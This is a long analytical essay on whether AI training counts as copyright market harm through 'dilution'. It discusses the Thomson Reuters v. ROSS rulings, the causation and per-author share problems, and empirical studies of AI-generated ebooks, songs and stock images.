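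*Warhol* also fits dilution badly. Making the pictures and licensing one of them were both uses of Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, so the Court could judge the licence without judging the rest. An AI-generated mystery that takes none of a novelist's expression isn't a use of her books under copyright law, so the training is the only use, and the mystery is a consequence of it. The separate-use argument is therefore strongest when an output infringes, because the novelist can then bring another lawsuit, and weakest for the lawful outputs that dilution is about. Critics' other argument, that losses to lawful works never count, is stronger here because it doesn't depend on how many uses there are.

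### What ROSS took from Westlaw

One appeals court, the Third Circuit, has ruled on a version of this problem. ROSS Intelligence asked it whether fair use protected the company's "internal use" of a competitor's text to train a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The court ruled that fair use did not protect that use.

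ROSS began as a student project at the University of Toronto. Its founders wanted to let lawyers ask a question in ordinary English and get the passages from judicial opinions that answered it. They had about ten million opinions, which nobody owns, but the software also needed examples of questions paired with good and bad answers. According to Judge Bibas (2025) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, ROSS asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor.

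ROSS then bought its examples from LegalEase, whose lawyers and subcontractors wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. For thousands of the questions, they used Westlaw's headnotes because these were "an easy way" to frame a question. The passage labelled great was most often the one Westlaw had already linked to the headnote.

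The real memos are under seal, so Judge Bibas made up an example. His headnote defines originality in copyright as independent creation plus a minimal degree of creativity, and his memo has the same definition phrased as a question.

ROSS's customers never saw any of this. But ROSS advertised its service as a competitor to Westlaw, with prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed its service the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

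### Judge Bibas's ruling

Judge Bibas normally sits on the Third Circuit, but he handled this case as a trial judge. In 2023 he left most of it to a jury. He postponed the trial in 2024 after studying the material again, and in February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters on fair use without a trial.

Judge Bibas's ruling covers about a tenth of the 21,787 headnotes that Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of copying. ROSS's expert had reported that 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the memo questions and differed from the underlying opinions. Bibas compared the texts one by one and found that no reasonable jury could doubt that 2,243 headnotes had been copied. He held that they were original enough for copyright, comparing an editor who picks out the important words of an opinion to a sculptor who chooses what to cut from a block of marble.

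Judge Bibas found that ROSS's use wasn't transformative, because ROSS used the headnotes to build a tool that did much the same job as Westlaw. On the fourth factor, he counted harm to both the legal research market, where ROSS meant to sell a substitute for Westlaw, and a potential market for data to train legal AI. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that ROSS lost on both because it hadn't produced enough evidence to rule the harm out. Bibas added that ROSS could have built its own product without infringing.

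Harm to the training-data market is a form of lost licensing fees, which Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count four months later. The harm in the legal research market is more relevant to dilution. Westlaw lost customers to a product that showed them none of Westlaw's headnotes, and Judge Bibas attributed that loss to ROSS's training copies.

Judge Bibas was less consistent about whether it mattered that ROSS's customers never received a headnote. He relied on that fact to find for ROSS on the third fair use factor, the amount copied, but still ruled against ROSS on the fourth, market effect. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, also complains that the opinion barely explains how ROSS's copying differed from the copying for plagiarism detection and book search that courts had allowed.

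Judge Bibas limited his ruling, writing, "Only non-generative AI is before me today" (quoted in Englund and Marino, 2025, *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, written for their law firm's clients).

### The Third Circuit's ruling

The appeal drew 22 outside briefs. EFF, library associations and the Internet Archive supported ROSS. Disney and other film studios, record labels and book publishers supported Thomson Reuters. None of them runs a legal database, but they presumably expected the ruling to affect their own disputes with AI companies. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, which also supported Thomson Reuters, explicitly raised market dilution as a harm separate from direct substitution and the loss of licensing markets.

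When the Third Circuit (2026) heard argument on 11 June, Judge Restrepo let ROSS's lawyer speak only a few sentences before telling him to turn to the fourth fair use factor. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that Judge Bove asked which market the factor refers to and pressed ROSS about its "ultimate product". ROSS argued that only harm to the market for the headnotes themselves should count. But it conceded that "at some level" its product and Westlaw's were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

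ROSS relied heavily on a ruling the same court had issued in April in *ASTM v. UpCodes*. A website had republished private technical standards that lawmakers had incorporated into building codes, and the court found that this was probably fair use, even though the copying was word for word. Sterne Kessler warned that the precedent might also hurt ROSS, because Thomson Reuters had better evidence of harm than the owner of the standards, which had failed to prove that the website was taking over its market.

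In September, ROSS also alerted the judges to the Justice Department's statement in the OpenAI litigation. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

The judges ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that ROSS had wanted to be a direct competitor and had used Westlaw's material for "a highly similar purpose".

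She gave the training step little weight. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her as writing that using the headnotes to train software "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But ROSS trained the software "for the benefit of its legal-research platform", which helped lawyers find relevant law, just as the headnotes did.

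*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court dealt with the older cases. Google's book search had a different purpose from the books it scanned and could send readers to buy them, whereas ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw. In the software cases, from *Sega* to *Google v. Oracle*, the copying was necessary to reach functional elements that nobody owned. ROSS could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying".

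This time the court decided the third factor for Thomson Reuters. ROSS argued that it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and asked whether ROSS had taken more than it needed. Brinsa writes that ROSS also lost the fourth factor because it was building a substitute in Westlaw's market.

The decision doesn't settle whether dilution counts as copyright harm. ROSS's search engine produced no new works for the judges to assess, and Thomson Reuters won by pointing to one rival product. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this wasn't a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test its reasoning in the pending AI suits almost immediately.

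### What each side takes from ROSS

The Authors Alliance, which had filed a brief for ROSS, criticised the ruling on 2 October. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied merger, a doctrine that limits what copyright protects. Six days later the Copyright Alliance published the opposite reading, in which Madigan (2026) argued that the court's fair use analysis is bad news for companies whose models generate text (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*).

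Madigan's argument about separate uses has some merit. The Third Circuit treated training as one step towards a product and judged ROSS by the product. If a court can do that for a search engine, it is hard to argue that a language model's outputs are irrelevant to its training. The ruling binds trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not Judge Lee in California or Judge Stein in New York, who may still adopt its reasoning.

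The case also helps rightsholders because Thomson Reuters won on the fourth factor against a product that showed customers none of its expression and had learned rather little of it. ROSS's software mainly learned from the memos which passage answers which question, and that looks more like a fact or a method than an editor's prose. EFF says that losses to such a product never count.

But the differences are large. ROSS did the copying and also sold the rival product, so the competition didn't depend on what customers made with it. Before the argument, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes involve relatively little creativity and that ROSS competed more directly with the plaintiff than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do. ROSS also had only one purpose. Most customers of a general-purpose model will never ask it for a mystery, so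 the court's finding that ROSS and Westlaw shared a purpose wouldn't apply to the company that trains such a model.

The market was also unusual. Thomson Reuters has a registered copyright in Westlaw and its content, so a substitute for Westlaw comes close to being a substitute for the copyrighted work. The novelist with six mysteries about a harbour pilot has a copyright only in those books, and nobody owns the market for mysteries.

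The facts of *ROSS* offer little support for the dilution theory. The case does much more to weaken the argument that a court can consider only the training copy and not the harm from outputs. Critics of the theory would be wise to rely less on that argument.

### How much of the loss the copying caused

Even if harm from outputs counts, authors would have lost some sales to AI without the copying. Section 107 concerns the effect of "the use", which here means the unlicensed copying, not the existence of language models. A court should therefore compare the author's actual market with the market she would have faced if the developer had built its model without the disputed works.

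In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria wanted to know how the threat to the authors' sales would differ if developers couldn't copy the authors' books. He also wanted evidence that copyrighted books had made Llama better at writing competing books.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the novelist would sell 10,000 books a year if language models didn't exist. A developer trains one on everything it can find, including her mysteries, and her sales fall to 9,000. If the developer had used only licensed text, the model would have been a little worse at writing mysteries, and her sales would have fallen to 9,200. The copying therefore accounts for 200 of the 1,000 lost sales, and she would have lost the other 800 even to a model trained lawfully.

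The result depends heavily on what the developer would have built instead. In the table, her sales with the full model stay at 9,000, and only the alternative changes.

| What the developer would have built without the copying | Her sales in that case | Loss due to the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| A weak model trained on public-domain books | 9,700 | 700 |
| A model trained on licensed text | 9,200 | 200 |
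| A licensed model as good as the full one | 9,000 | 0 |

OpenAI told the House of Lords that public-domain books alone wouldn't produce an adequate system, and the Justice Department predicts that only the largest companies could afford licences. Both statements were meant to help developers, but they imply that many models would be worse, or wouldn't exist, without the copying. That moves the case towards the top of the table, where the copying causes most of the loss.

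Rightsholders have the opposite problem, because the Copyright Alliance says that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. If so, a developer could have licensed what it needed and built a model nearly as good, and the novelist would have lost most of the same sales. In the last row, where licensing works perfectly, the copying cost authors only the licensing fees, which Judges Alsup and Chhabria wouldn't count as harm.

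Timing can matter as well as quality. A developer that had to negotiate with thousands of publishers might produce an equally good model two years later. The copying would then have caused only two years of lost sales.

The Third Circuit held it against ROSS that the company could have written its questions from free opinions, because this meant the copying wasn't necessary. The same fact helps ROSS on causation, since a search engine trained on questions written that way might have taken the same customers from Westlaw, only later. If each of the 2,243 headnotes went into one memo, they correspond to about 9 per cent of the 25,000 memos, but that figure doesn't show how much worse the search engine would have been without them.

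The burden of proof also matters. Applied to AI, the rule from the case about President Ford's memoirs would first require the novelist to show a reasonable probability that the copying caused her loss, which the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* didn't do. The developer would then have to prove that she would have lost the sales anyway. Shifting the burden this way seems sensible because the developer, unlike the novelist, knows what went into its model and can train another without the disputed works, at least on a small scale.

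### One author's share

So far the example has removed every unlicensed work from the training data at once, but the novelist is suing over only six books. Suppose the developer copied 200,000 books without permission, including her six, and together they account for the 200 sales she lost. If each book contributed equally, her six account for 0.006 of a sale. A model trained without only those six would write mysteries just as well.

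Lawyers for authors will answer that a court must consider what would happen if the conduct became widespread. The rule helped Thomson Reuters, which argued in its *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) that uses like ROSS's would harm its market if they spread. Every start-up that copied the headnotes might build another substitute for Westlaw.

The rule helps the novelist less than it seems to. A court applying it usually imagines many copiers of the same work. But if every AI company copied her six mysteries, each model would still write almost exactly as it would have without them. To reach the full 200 sales, a court has to imagine many works being copied too, and treat the conduct as copying books in general.

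Judge Chhabria's opinion contains both versions. He asked the authors about the copying of their own books, a test under which nearly every author's loss would be close to zero. He also demanded proof that training on copyrighted books improves a model, which treats the books as a group. The theory must depend on the second version, because otherwise a dilution claim would fail in every case over a large model, however many authors the model put out of work.

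There is some sense in considering the copies together. If a baker stole a cup of flour from each of 200,000 farms that also sell bread, and then undersold them all, it would be strange if he could defeat each farmer's claim by arguing that one cup made no difference to his business. The Second Circuit took a similarly broad view of Texaco's photocopying, using eight articles as a sample of the company's researchers' general practice.

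But each photocopied article had its own price at the clearing house, so the losses in that case could be added up article by article. The novelist's losses can't be added up that way. She is claiming only the 200 sales she lost of her own books, but almost all of that loss came from the copying of other people's work, over which she has no rights. Matthew Sag objects that dilution is a collective harm and that individual rights are poorly suited to it, and he seems right on this point.

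Her own share would be larger if customers used the model to imitate her. A model trained without her six harbour pilot mysteries might imitate them poorly even if it were trained on every other mystery in print, so removing those books could make a real difference. The comparison therefore fits Jacqueline Charlesworth's narrower theory, which requires output recognisably derived from a particular author, better than it fits Judge Chhabria's.

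A class action might also solve this problem. If everyone who wrote the 200,000 books sued together, a court could make a single comparison with all of the books removed from the training data, and nobody would need to trace a lost sale to six titles. But class members need similar claims, and Judge Chhabria expected dilution to hurt unknown authors far more than famous ones.

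## Whether AI works are displacing human ones

The Electronic Frontier Foundation calls the flood of AI works "imagined", while rightsholders say it has begun. Both sides can find support in the research, because "flood" can mean several things. Thousands of machine-written mysteries may go on sale and find no readers. If people do read them, human novelists may not earn less, provided people read more books in total. Even if novelists do earn less, training on copyrighted books may not be the reason.

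Researchers have measured the supply of AI works well and the demand for them fairly well. They have much less evidence about what human creators earn, and it comes mainly from one study of stock images and one of self-published novels. Evidence on the effect of training is limited almost entirely to experiments with short passages of literary prose.

### How much AI work goes on sale

The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted the new English-language ebooks on Amazon each month. The count was steady at about 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It detected almost no AI text in books released before 2023. The share of new books with some AI text then rose to 30 per cent during 2023,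 45 per cent during 2024 and more than 60 per cent during 2025.

Detectors make mistakes, but a simple check supports these figures. If people have kept releasing 100,000 books a month without AI, AI would account for about two-thirds of the 300,000 released in a month of late 2025, which is close to what the detector found. This match also suggests that AI books have so far added to human ones instead of replacing them.

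The growth was fastest in practical non-fiction. Reimers and Waldfogel found nine times as many new travel books in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022, and five times as many self-help books, but only about three times as many romances. Judge Chhabria had guessed that informational works such as gardening guides would be among the most exposed.

For songs, the best figures come from streaming services. The French service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days they made up more than half of everything delivered. The music publishers had cited 60,000 a day for January. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it gains if the problem looks large, but Apple has reported something similar. According to AppleInsider's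 *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*, an Apple vice president said in April that more than a third of the tracks reaching its service were entirely AI-generated.

Stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license, show the same pattern. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, estimates that accepting AI work increased the number of new images on one large marketplace by 136 per cent. Rightsholders are plainly right on the narrow point that a great deal of AI work is reaching the market.

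### How much of it people buy or hear

Demand varies much more from one market to another.

| Market | AI share of supply | AI share of sales or plays |
|---|---|---|
| Stock images on one marketplace | About 64% of new images | About 60% of sales |
| Self-published genre fiction on Amazon, 2023–26 | 20% of titles | 12.1% of copies sold |
| Songs on Deezer, October 2026 | Over 50% of uploads on peak days | 1–3% of plays, many of them fraudulent |
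| Songs on Apple Music, April 2026 | Over a third of uploads | Under 0.5% of listening |

The stock image shares follow from Goldberg's growth estimates. They are rough, because his estimates average over many small markets.

The gap is widest for songs. AI tracks account for between 1 and 3 per cent of plays on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 per cent of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters typically upload tracks and use software to play them repeatedly and collect royalties. If AI tracks made up 3 per cent of plays and 85 per cent of those were fake, genuine plays of AI songs were only about 0.45 per cent of the total. Apple's figure is almost the same. Apple also found about two billion fraudulent streams in 2025, though not all of them involved AI music, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge*.

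Listening to AI music has not clearly grown with supply either. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported in May that AI tracks made up about 44 per cent of Deezer's daily uploads but less than 3 per cent of its streams, with no sustained rise in listening. By October uploads had increased again, and Deezer still put AI tracks' share of plays at 1 to 3 per cent. The share could have doubled within that range, but a much larger increase would have taken it above 3 per cent.

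Deezer is partly responsible for this, because it keeps tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. It had excluded 42 million of them by August 2026. People might play AI songs more on a service that recommended them as freely as human ones, so Deezer's figures are a poor guide to what would happen without such controls.

Listeners may also not know when they are hearing AI music. In a survey Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 per cent of people could not tell two AI songs from a human one in a blind test. A year later the company examined the playlists of more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 per cent of them had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, although 74 per cent of streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had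 none. But a single track in a playlist of hundreds is enough to count, so these people may have listened to very little AI music.

Readers of genre fiction have bought much more AI work. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, randomly sampled 14,419 ebooks self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, most of them romances, thrillers or fantasy. They ran the full text of every chapter through the AI detector Pangram and matched each book to its daily sales. They counted a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it.

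Those books made up 20 per cent of the sample but only 12.1 per cent of sales, and just 10 per cent of the top 5 per cent of books by sales. But their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000. None of the books came with a statement of whether it contained AI text.

Most AI books sell badly, and some producers make up for that with volume. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies in total, an average of fewer than 250 per book.

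Reimers and Waldfogel, who studied all kinds of ebooks, also found weak demand for each AI title. They used the number of customer ratings to estimate how many people read a book, after checking that ratings rise with sales. Books with AI text received on average about 61 per cent fewer ratings than books without it in the same category and month, though the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Most of the gap arose because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. When the economists compared books by the same author, a little over a third of it remained.

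They also estimated how much readers gained in consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. By this measure, AI books made the new releases of 2025 about 7 per cent more valuable to readers, with a range of roughly 3 to 10 per cent depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. The gain is modest given that the number of new titles tripled, but it is the kind of public benefit that EFF wants courts to weigh.

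### Lost sales in stock images

Stock images provide the clearest evidence that AI works take sales from human ones, because one marketplace ran something close to an experiment. In December 2022 it began to accept AI images, but it still banned those that showed real brands or were meant for news. Sellers had to label AI work, and the platform suspended those it caught lying.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the branded images as a comparison group. They collected about 3.28 million images and sorted them into 1,841 small markets by search term, such as "tennis ball" or "road rage". In 395 of these markets, the term was a brand. The two kinds of market had followed similar trends before the change, so if human-made images then did worse in ordinary markets than in branded ones, the new AI images were the likely cause.

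In the version of the study that Goldberg presented in May 2026, sales of images made without AI fell by 28 per cent, although total image sales rose by 82 per cent. The number of artists selling such images fell by 29 per cent, and they produced 15 per cent fewer of them. The marketplace charges the same for every picture and gives the artist a third of the net price, so royalties fall almost in proportion to sales. Buyers could see the labels, so they knowingly chose AI images.

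The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Goldberg and Lam's 2025 version put the growth in total sales at 39 per cent, less than half the later estimate. They could not see the marketplace's sales records, so they checked whether each image had ever sold. This measure works reasonably well where most images sell once or never. The comparison could also exaggerate the harm if photographers who lost business in ordinary markets moved into branded markets and sold more there.

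Sales of human-made images can also fall without an equal fall in people's incomes. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, an article for Stanford's business school, Waikar (2025) quotes Goldberg on sellers who have taken up AI and may now sell more than before. The drop in their human-made images still appears in the study as a loss. Goldberg thinks the artists who left were probably the weaker ones, since the quality of the remaining human-made images rose slightly. Asked about less competitive sellers being squeezed out, he said he wasn't sure it was a bad thing.

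Even so, EFF can't fairly call this displacement imagined, though the finding leaves its legal argument untouched.

### Illustrators who post less

A study of Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post anime- and manga-style drawings, found a similar but smaller effect on how much people produce. NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at that style, came out in October 2022. By November, about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4 per cent of new comics were, because the generator couldn't keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next.

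*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compared illustrators with comic artists, leaving out the few who had adopted AI. The illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to the comic artists'. The fall was 14.3 per cent among illustrators who linked to sites where they sold subscriptions or other work. Each illustration also received fewer bookmarks from viewers.

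Many of these artists show work for free to attract paying subscribers and commissions, so fewer bookmarks probably mean less income later. Kim and colleagues couldn't confirm this because Pixiv doesn't record what the artists earned.

Artists may also stop posting in protest. Fu (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, found that creators became less active on one Chinese art site after it launched its own image generator, and more active on another, at least for a while, after it banned AI art. Kim and colleagues have some evidence that competition mattered too. Uploads and bookmarks fell most for illustrators who drew characters that many AI users had also taken up, whereas a general protest against AI would presumably have affected all illustrators alike.

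### What novelists earn

The two main studies of books seem to disagree. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI has diluted the market for genre fiction, while Reimers and Waldfogel find that it has not displaced authors who were already writing.

The most striking numbers in the genre fiction study are the least useful, because the sample includes only books released since January 2023. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of sampled books that sold in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while the revenue from them grew only 8.9-fold, so average revenue per book fell. But every book in the sample was new at the start, most were not three years later, and books usually sell best when they are new. The average would probably have fallen even if nobody had used AI.

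Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only each book's advance orders and first three months of sales. Average revenue fell in six of eight genres between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so the overall decline wasn't due only to unpopular AI books lowering the average.

Something other than AI could have caused the fall, and the researchers describe their comparisons as "associational". They point out that revenue per human-written book rose by 35 per cent in the remaining genre, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, and which AI had reached latest and least. That fits the dilution theory, but it is only one genre out of eight. Revenue per book also rose for every group in 2024, when AI books were already spreading quickly, and fell only afterwards, which fits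 the theory less well.

Changes in who writes without AI could also distort the comparison. If the most successful authors had taken up AI, the average for the rest would have fallen even if none of them lost readers. But Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to adopt AI. Their move to AI should have raised the average for books without AI text, but that average fell. On this point, the evidence strengthens the case for dilution.

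They base their own conclusion on different measurements. They collected all 479,650 books released since 2008 in eight small Amazon categories, including economics, world history and mysteries with women sleuths. They then tracked how much authors who first published between 2010 and 2022 were releasing, and found that this output held steady until mid-2023 and then rose. In their broader sample, human-written books attracted about as many readers as before.

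Judge Chhabria's main worry about market dilution was that authors would lose their incentive to write. Established authors are publishing more, which is the opposite of what happened with images. But novelists may be publishing more because each book now earns them less, and some of these authors are using AI themselves. The study measures releases and ratings, not income.

Both results could be true. Readers of self-published genre fiction go through many similar books and often don't know the author, and losses in that market could be hidden in an average that includes cookbooks, histories and novels from large publishers. Ratings are also an imprecise measure for recent books. To compare old and new books fairly, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how many ratings each would have after six years, so for a book released in 2025 they had to project most of the total.

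Neither study shows what an individual novelist earns in a year. If each of her books brings in 20 per cent less but she publishes five a year instead of four, she earns the same income for more work. Her case would appear as a loss in the genre fiction study and as increased output in the study of established authors.

The results also provide little evidence about the authors who have sued. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their findings as an answer to Judge Chhabria's questions to the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. The findings do answer one of those questions, by showing that human-written and AI-assisted books compete for the same buyers. But all but a handful of the books studied were self-published ebooks, and most of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs are well-known authors with established publishers.

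### Forecasts about songwriters

None of the streaming figures shows that songwriters have lost income. They suggest that any loss so far is very small, because AI songs get few of the plays that earn royalties. Deezer doesn't pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent, so on its figures the AI songs' share of the royalty pool could be nearer half a per cent than the 3 per cent the music publishers cite. The lower figure agrees with what Universal told its investors.

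Rightsholders therefore rely on forecasts. Wendel's October announcement cites a study by CISAC, an international body for the societies that collect songwriters' royalties, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. They put nearly 25 per cent of music creators' revenue "at risk by 2028", or as much as €4 billion. CISAC's members want payment for AI training, and Deezer took part in the study, so the forecast comes from interested parties. "At risk" is also weaker than a prediction of loss. AI songs would need a far larger share of genuine listening than either Deezer or Apple had reported by late 2026 for competition to cause a loss near that size.

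Public opinion also offers little evidence either way. In Deezer's 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 69 per cent thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, while 61 per cent of streaming users said they would listen to some at least once out of curiosity.

Songs may differ from stock images because their buyers want different things. A journalist who needs a picture of an angry driver seldom cares who took it, while many listeners follow particular singers. How the seller treats AI work also matters. The image marketplace let buyers search for AI pictures alongside human ones, while Deezer shows AI songs only to people who look for them. Genre fiction falls between these cases because its readers care somewhat about authors, but no label told them which books used AI.

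### Whether training on copyrighted books made the difference

The sales studies don't separate the harm done by unlicensed copying from the harm AI would have done without it. Goldberg and Lam could see that a seller had used AI, but they compared markets that admitted AI images with markets that didn't. That comparison would give the same result whether the image generators had trained on pirated photographs or licensed ones.

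*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from an experiment on literary fiction. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and asked them to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. The 50 included Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Junot Díaz, one of the authors who sued Meta. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions.

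The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 living authors in the group and used them to fine-tune a separate version of ChatGPT for each author. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. They left out the passages that the writers and models were trying to imitate, and checked that the fine-tuned versions didn't simply repeat the books.

The 28 writers judged the passages, as did 516 college-educated readers recruited online. Neither group knew which passages were human-written, and the writers never judged their own work. The table gives the approximate share of comparisons in which each group preferred the AI passage.

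| Judges and question | Model given instructions only | Model fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning on an author's books greatly changed readers' preferences, especially among the trained writers, who had strongly preferred human work before but now favored the AI's. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a 2026 experiment with expert writers and lay readers, found the same reversal. These results are evidence that training on particular books can help a model compete with their authors.

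But even the models that worked from instructions alone had already trained on enormous collections of text that included copyrighted books, so the experiment shows only what additional training on one author's work adds. It can't show how well a model would write if its developer had used only licensed or public-domain text, which is the evidence Judge Chhabria's version of the theory requires. It supports Jacqueline Charlesworth's narrower theory much better, because that theory concerns output that imitates a particular author.

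Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon similarly conclude that building a model from one author's works to imitate her should not be fair use, and that the case for fair use is stronger for general-purpose models. They add that ordinary readers already preferred the general models' writing, so those models might compete with authors too.

The researchers are less persuasive when they argue that famous authors are more exposed than Judge Chhabria believed. He thought readers look for such authors by name, and a blind test removes the names. The experiment's judges compared an imitation by a graduate student with one by a machine, rather than an imitation with a new Margaret Atwood novel, and they spent no money. Passages of 450 words also do not show whether a model can sustain a plot for 300 pages. But the researchers used models from 2024, which are now well out of date, so the results may understate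 what current models can do from instructions alone.

The experiment also raises doubt about the counts of AI books. Pangram identified 97 per cent of the passages written from instructions but only 3 per cent of those from the fine-tuned models. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of how book reviewers say they suspect AI authorship, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. If some self-publishing authors use models fine-tuned on successful novelists, the sales studies probably classify their books as human. The studies would then understate how much AI fiction people buy, and would miss the books in which copying particular authors mattered most.

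Chakrabarty and colleagues also searched the best-selling titles in their genre fiction sample for traces of existing books. They looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. One example compares a churning stomach to "a fish out of water". Such phrases made up 45.0 per cent of the text in the top 50 books with substantial AI text and 37.7 per cent in the top 50 without any. Among the AI books, those with more of these phrases tended to earn more.

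A model that reproduces phrases found only in a few books may well have learned them from books, so this is weak evidence that training on books helps AI novels sell. Human authors reached 37.7 per cent without any model, so AI training isn't needed to explain most of the overlap. The researchers can't trace a phrase to a particular source or show that a developer copied it without permission. They also can't say whether the phrases helped to sell the books or just tend to appear in the kind of story that sells.

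## What accepting the theory would do to licensing, competition and the role of Congress

If a judge counts dilution as market harm and finds that it outweighs everything in the developer's favour, the training wasn't fair use and the developer has infringed. The developer can then buy licences, stop using the works or pay damages. Judge Chhabria expected most companies to buy licences. The *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2026), which eight music organisations filed in *Concord*, quotes his remark that developers "will only be forced to stop" if they are unwilling "to pay for the right to do it".

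Damages could be much larger than the harm. The Copyright Act lets owners who registered their works in time claim a sum for each work, generally between $750 and $30,000, without proving their losses. The novelist in the earlier example could therefore collect at least $4,500 for her six mysteries, even if they accounted for only 0.006 of a lost sale. The minimum for all 200,000 books in that example would be $150 million. A developer facing such a bill has a strong reason to buy licences before training.

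### A licence fee by another route

Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to treat the loss of licence fees for AI training as market harm, in rulings that the Electronic Frontier Foundation quotes in its *Concord* brief. Judge Chhabria wrote that the market for training licences "is not one that the plaintiffs are legally entitled to monopolize", and Judge Alsup wrote that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to exploit it. They reasoned that counting the lost fees would be circular, because an author is owed a fee only if the training wasn't fair use. The Supreme Court had warned of this circularity in *Google v. Oracle*.

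The RIAA and its allies answer that a market for training licences now exists. They argue that the rulings developers cite on circularity involved markets nobody had shown to exist, such as licensing snippets of songs for a school choir's arrangements or reduced images of concert posters for a biography. They want Judge Lee to follow the *Texaco* photocopying case, in which the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees as harm because publishers were already selling permission to photocopy.

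Licensing deals make the lost fee less hypothetical, but a company may pay for permission it doesn't need. EFF points out that the legal certainty a licence provides is worth paying for mainly because rightsholders are threatening to sue. In *Kadrey*, Meta gave the example of an artist who copies books to make confetti. Even if the artist were willing to pay, Meta argued, copyright wouldn't entitle the authors to a fee for every conceivable use of their books.

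The music organisations reply that confetti doesn't compete with books. That is a good answer, but it makes the claim for lost fees depend on dilution, because the fee now counts on the grounds that the model's outputs compete with the works it trained on.

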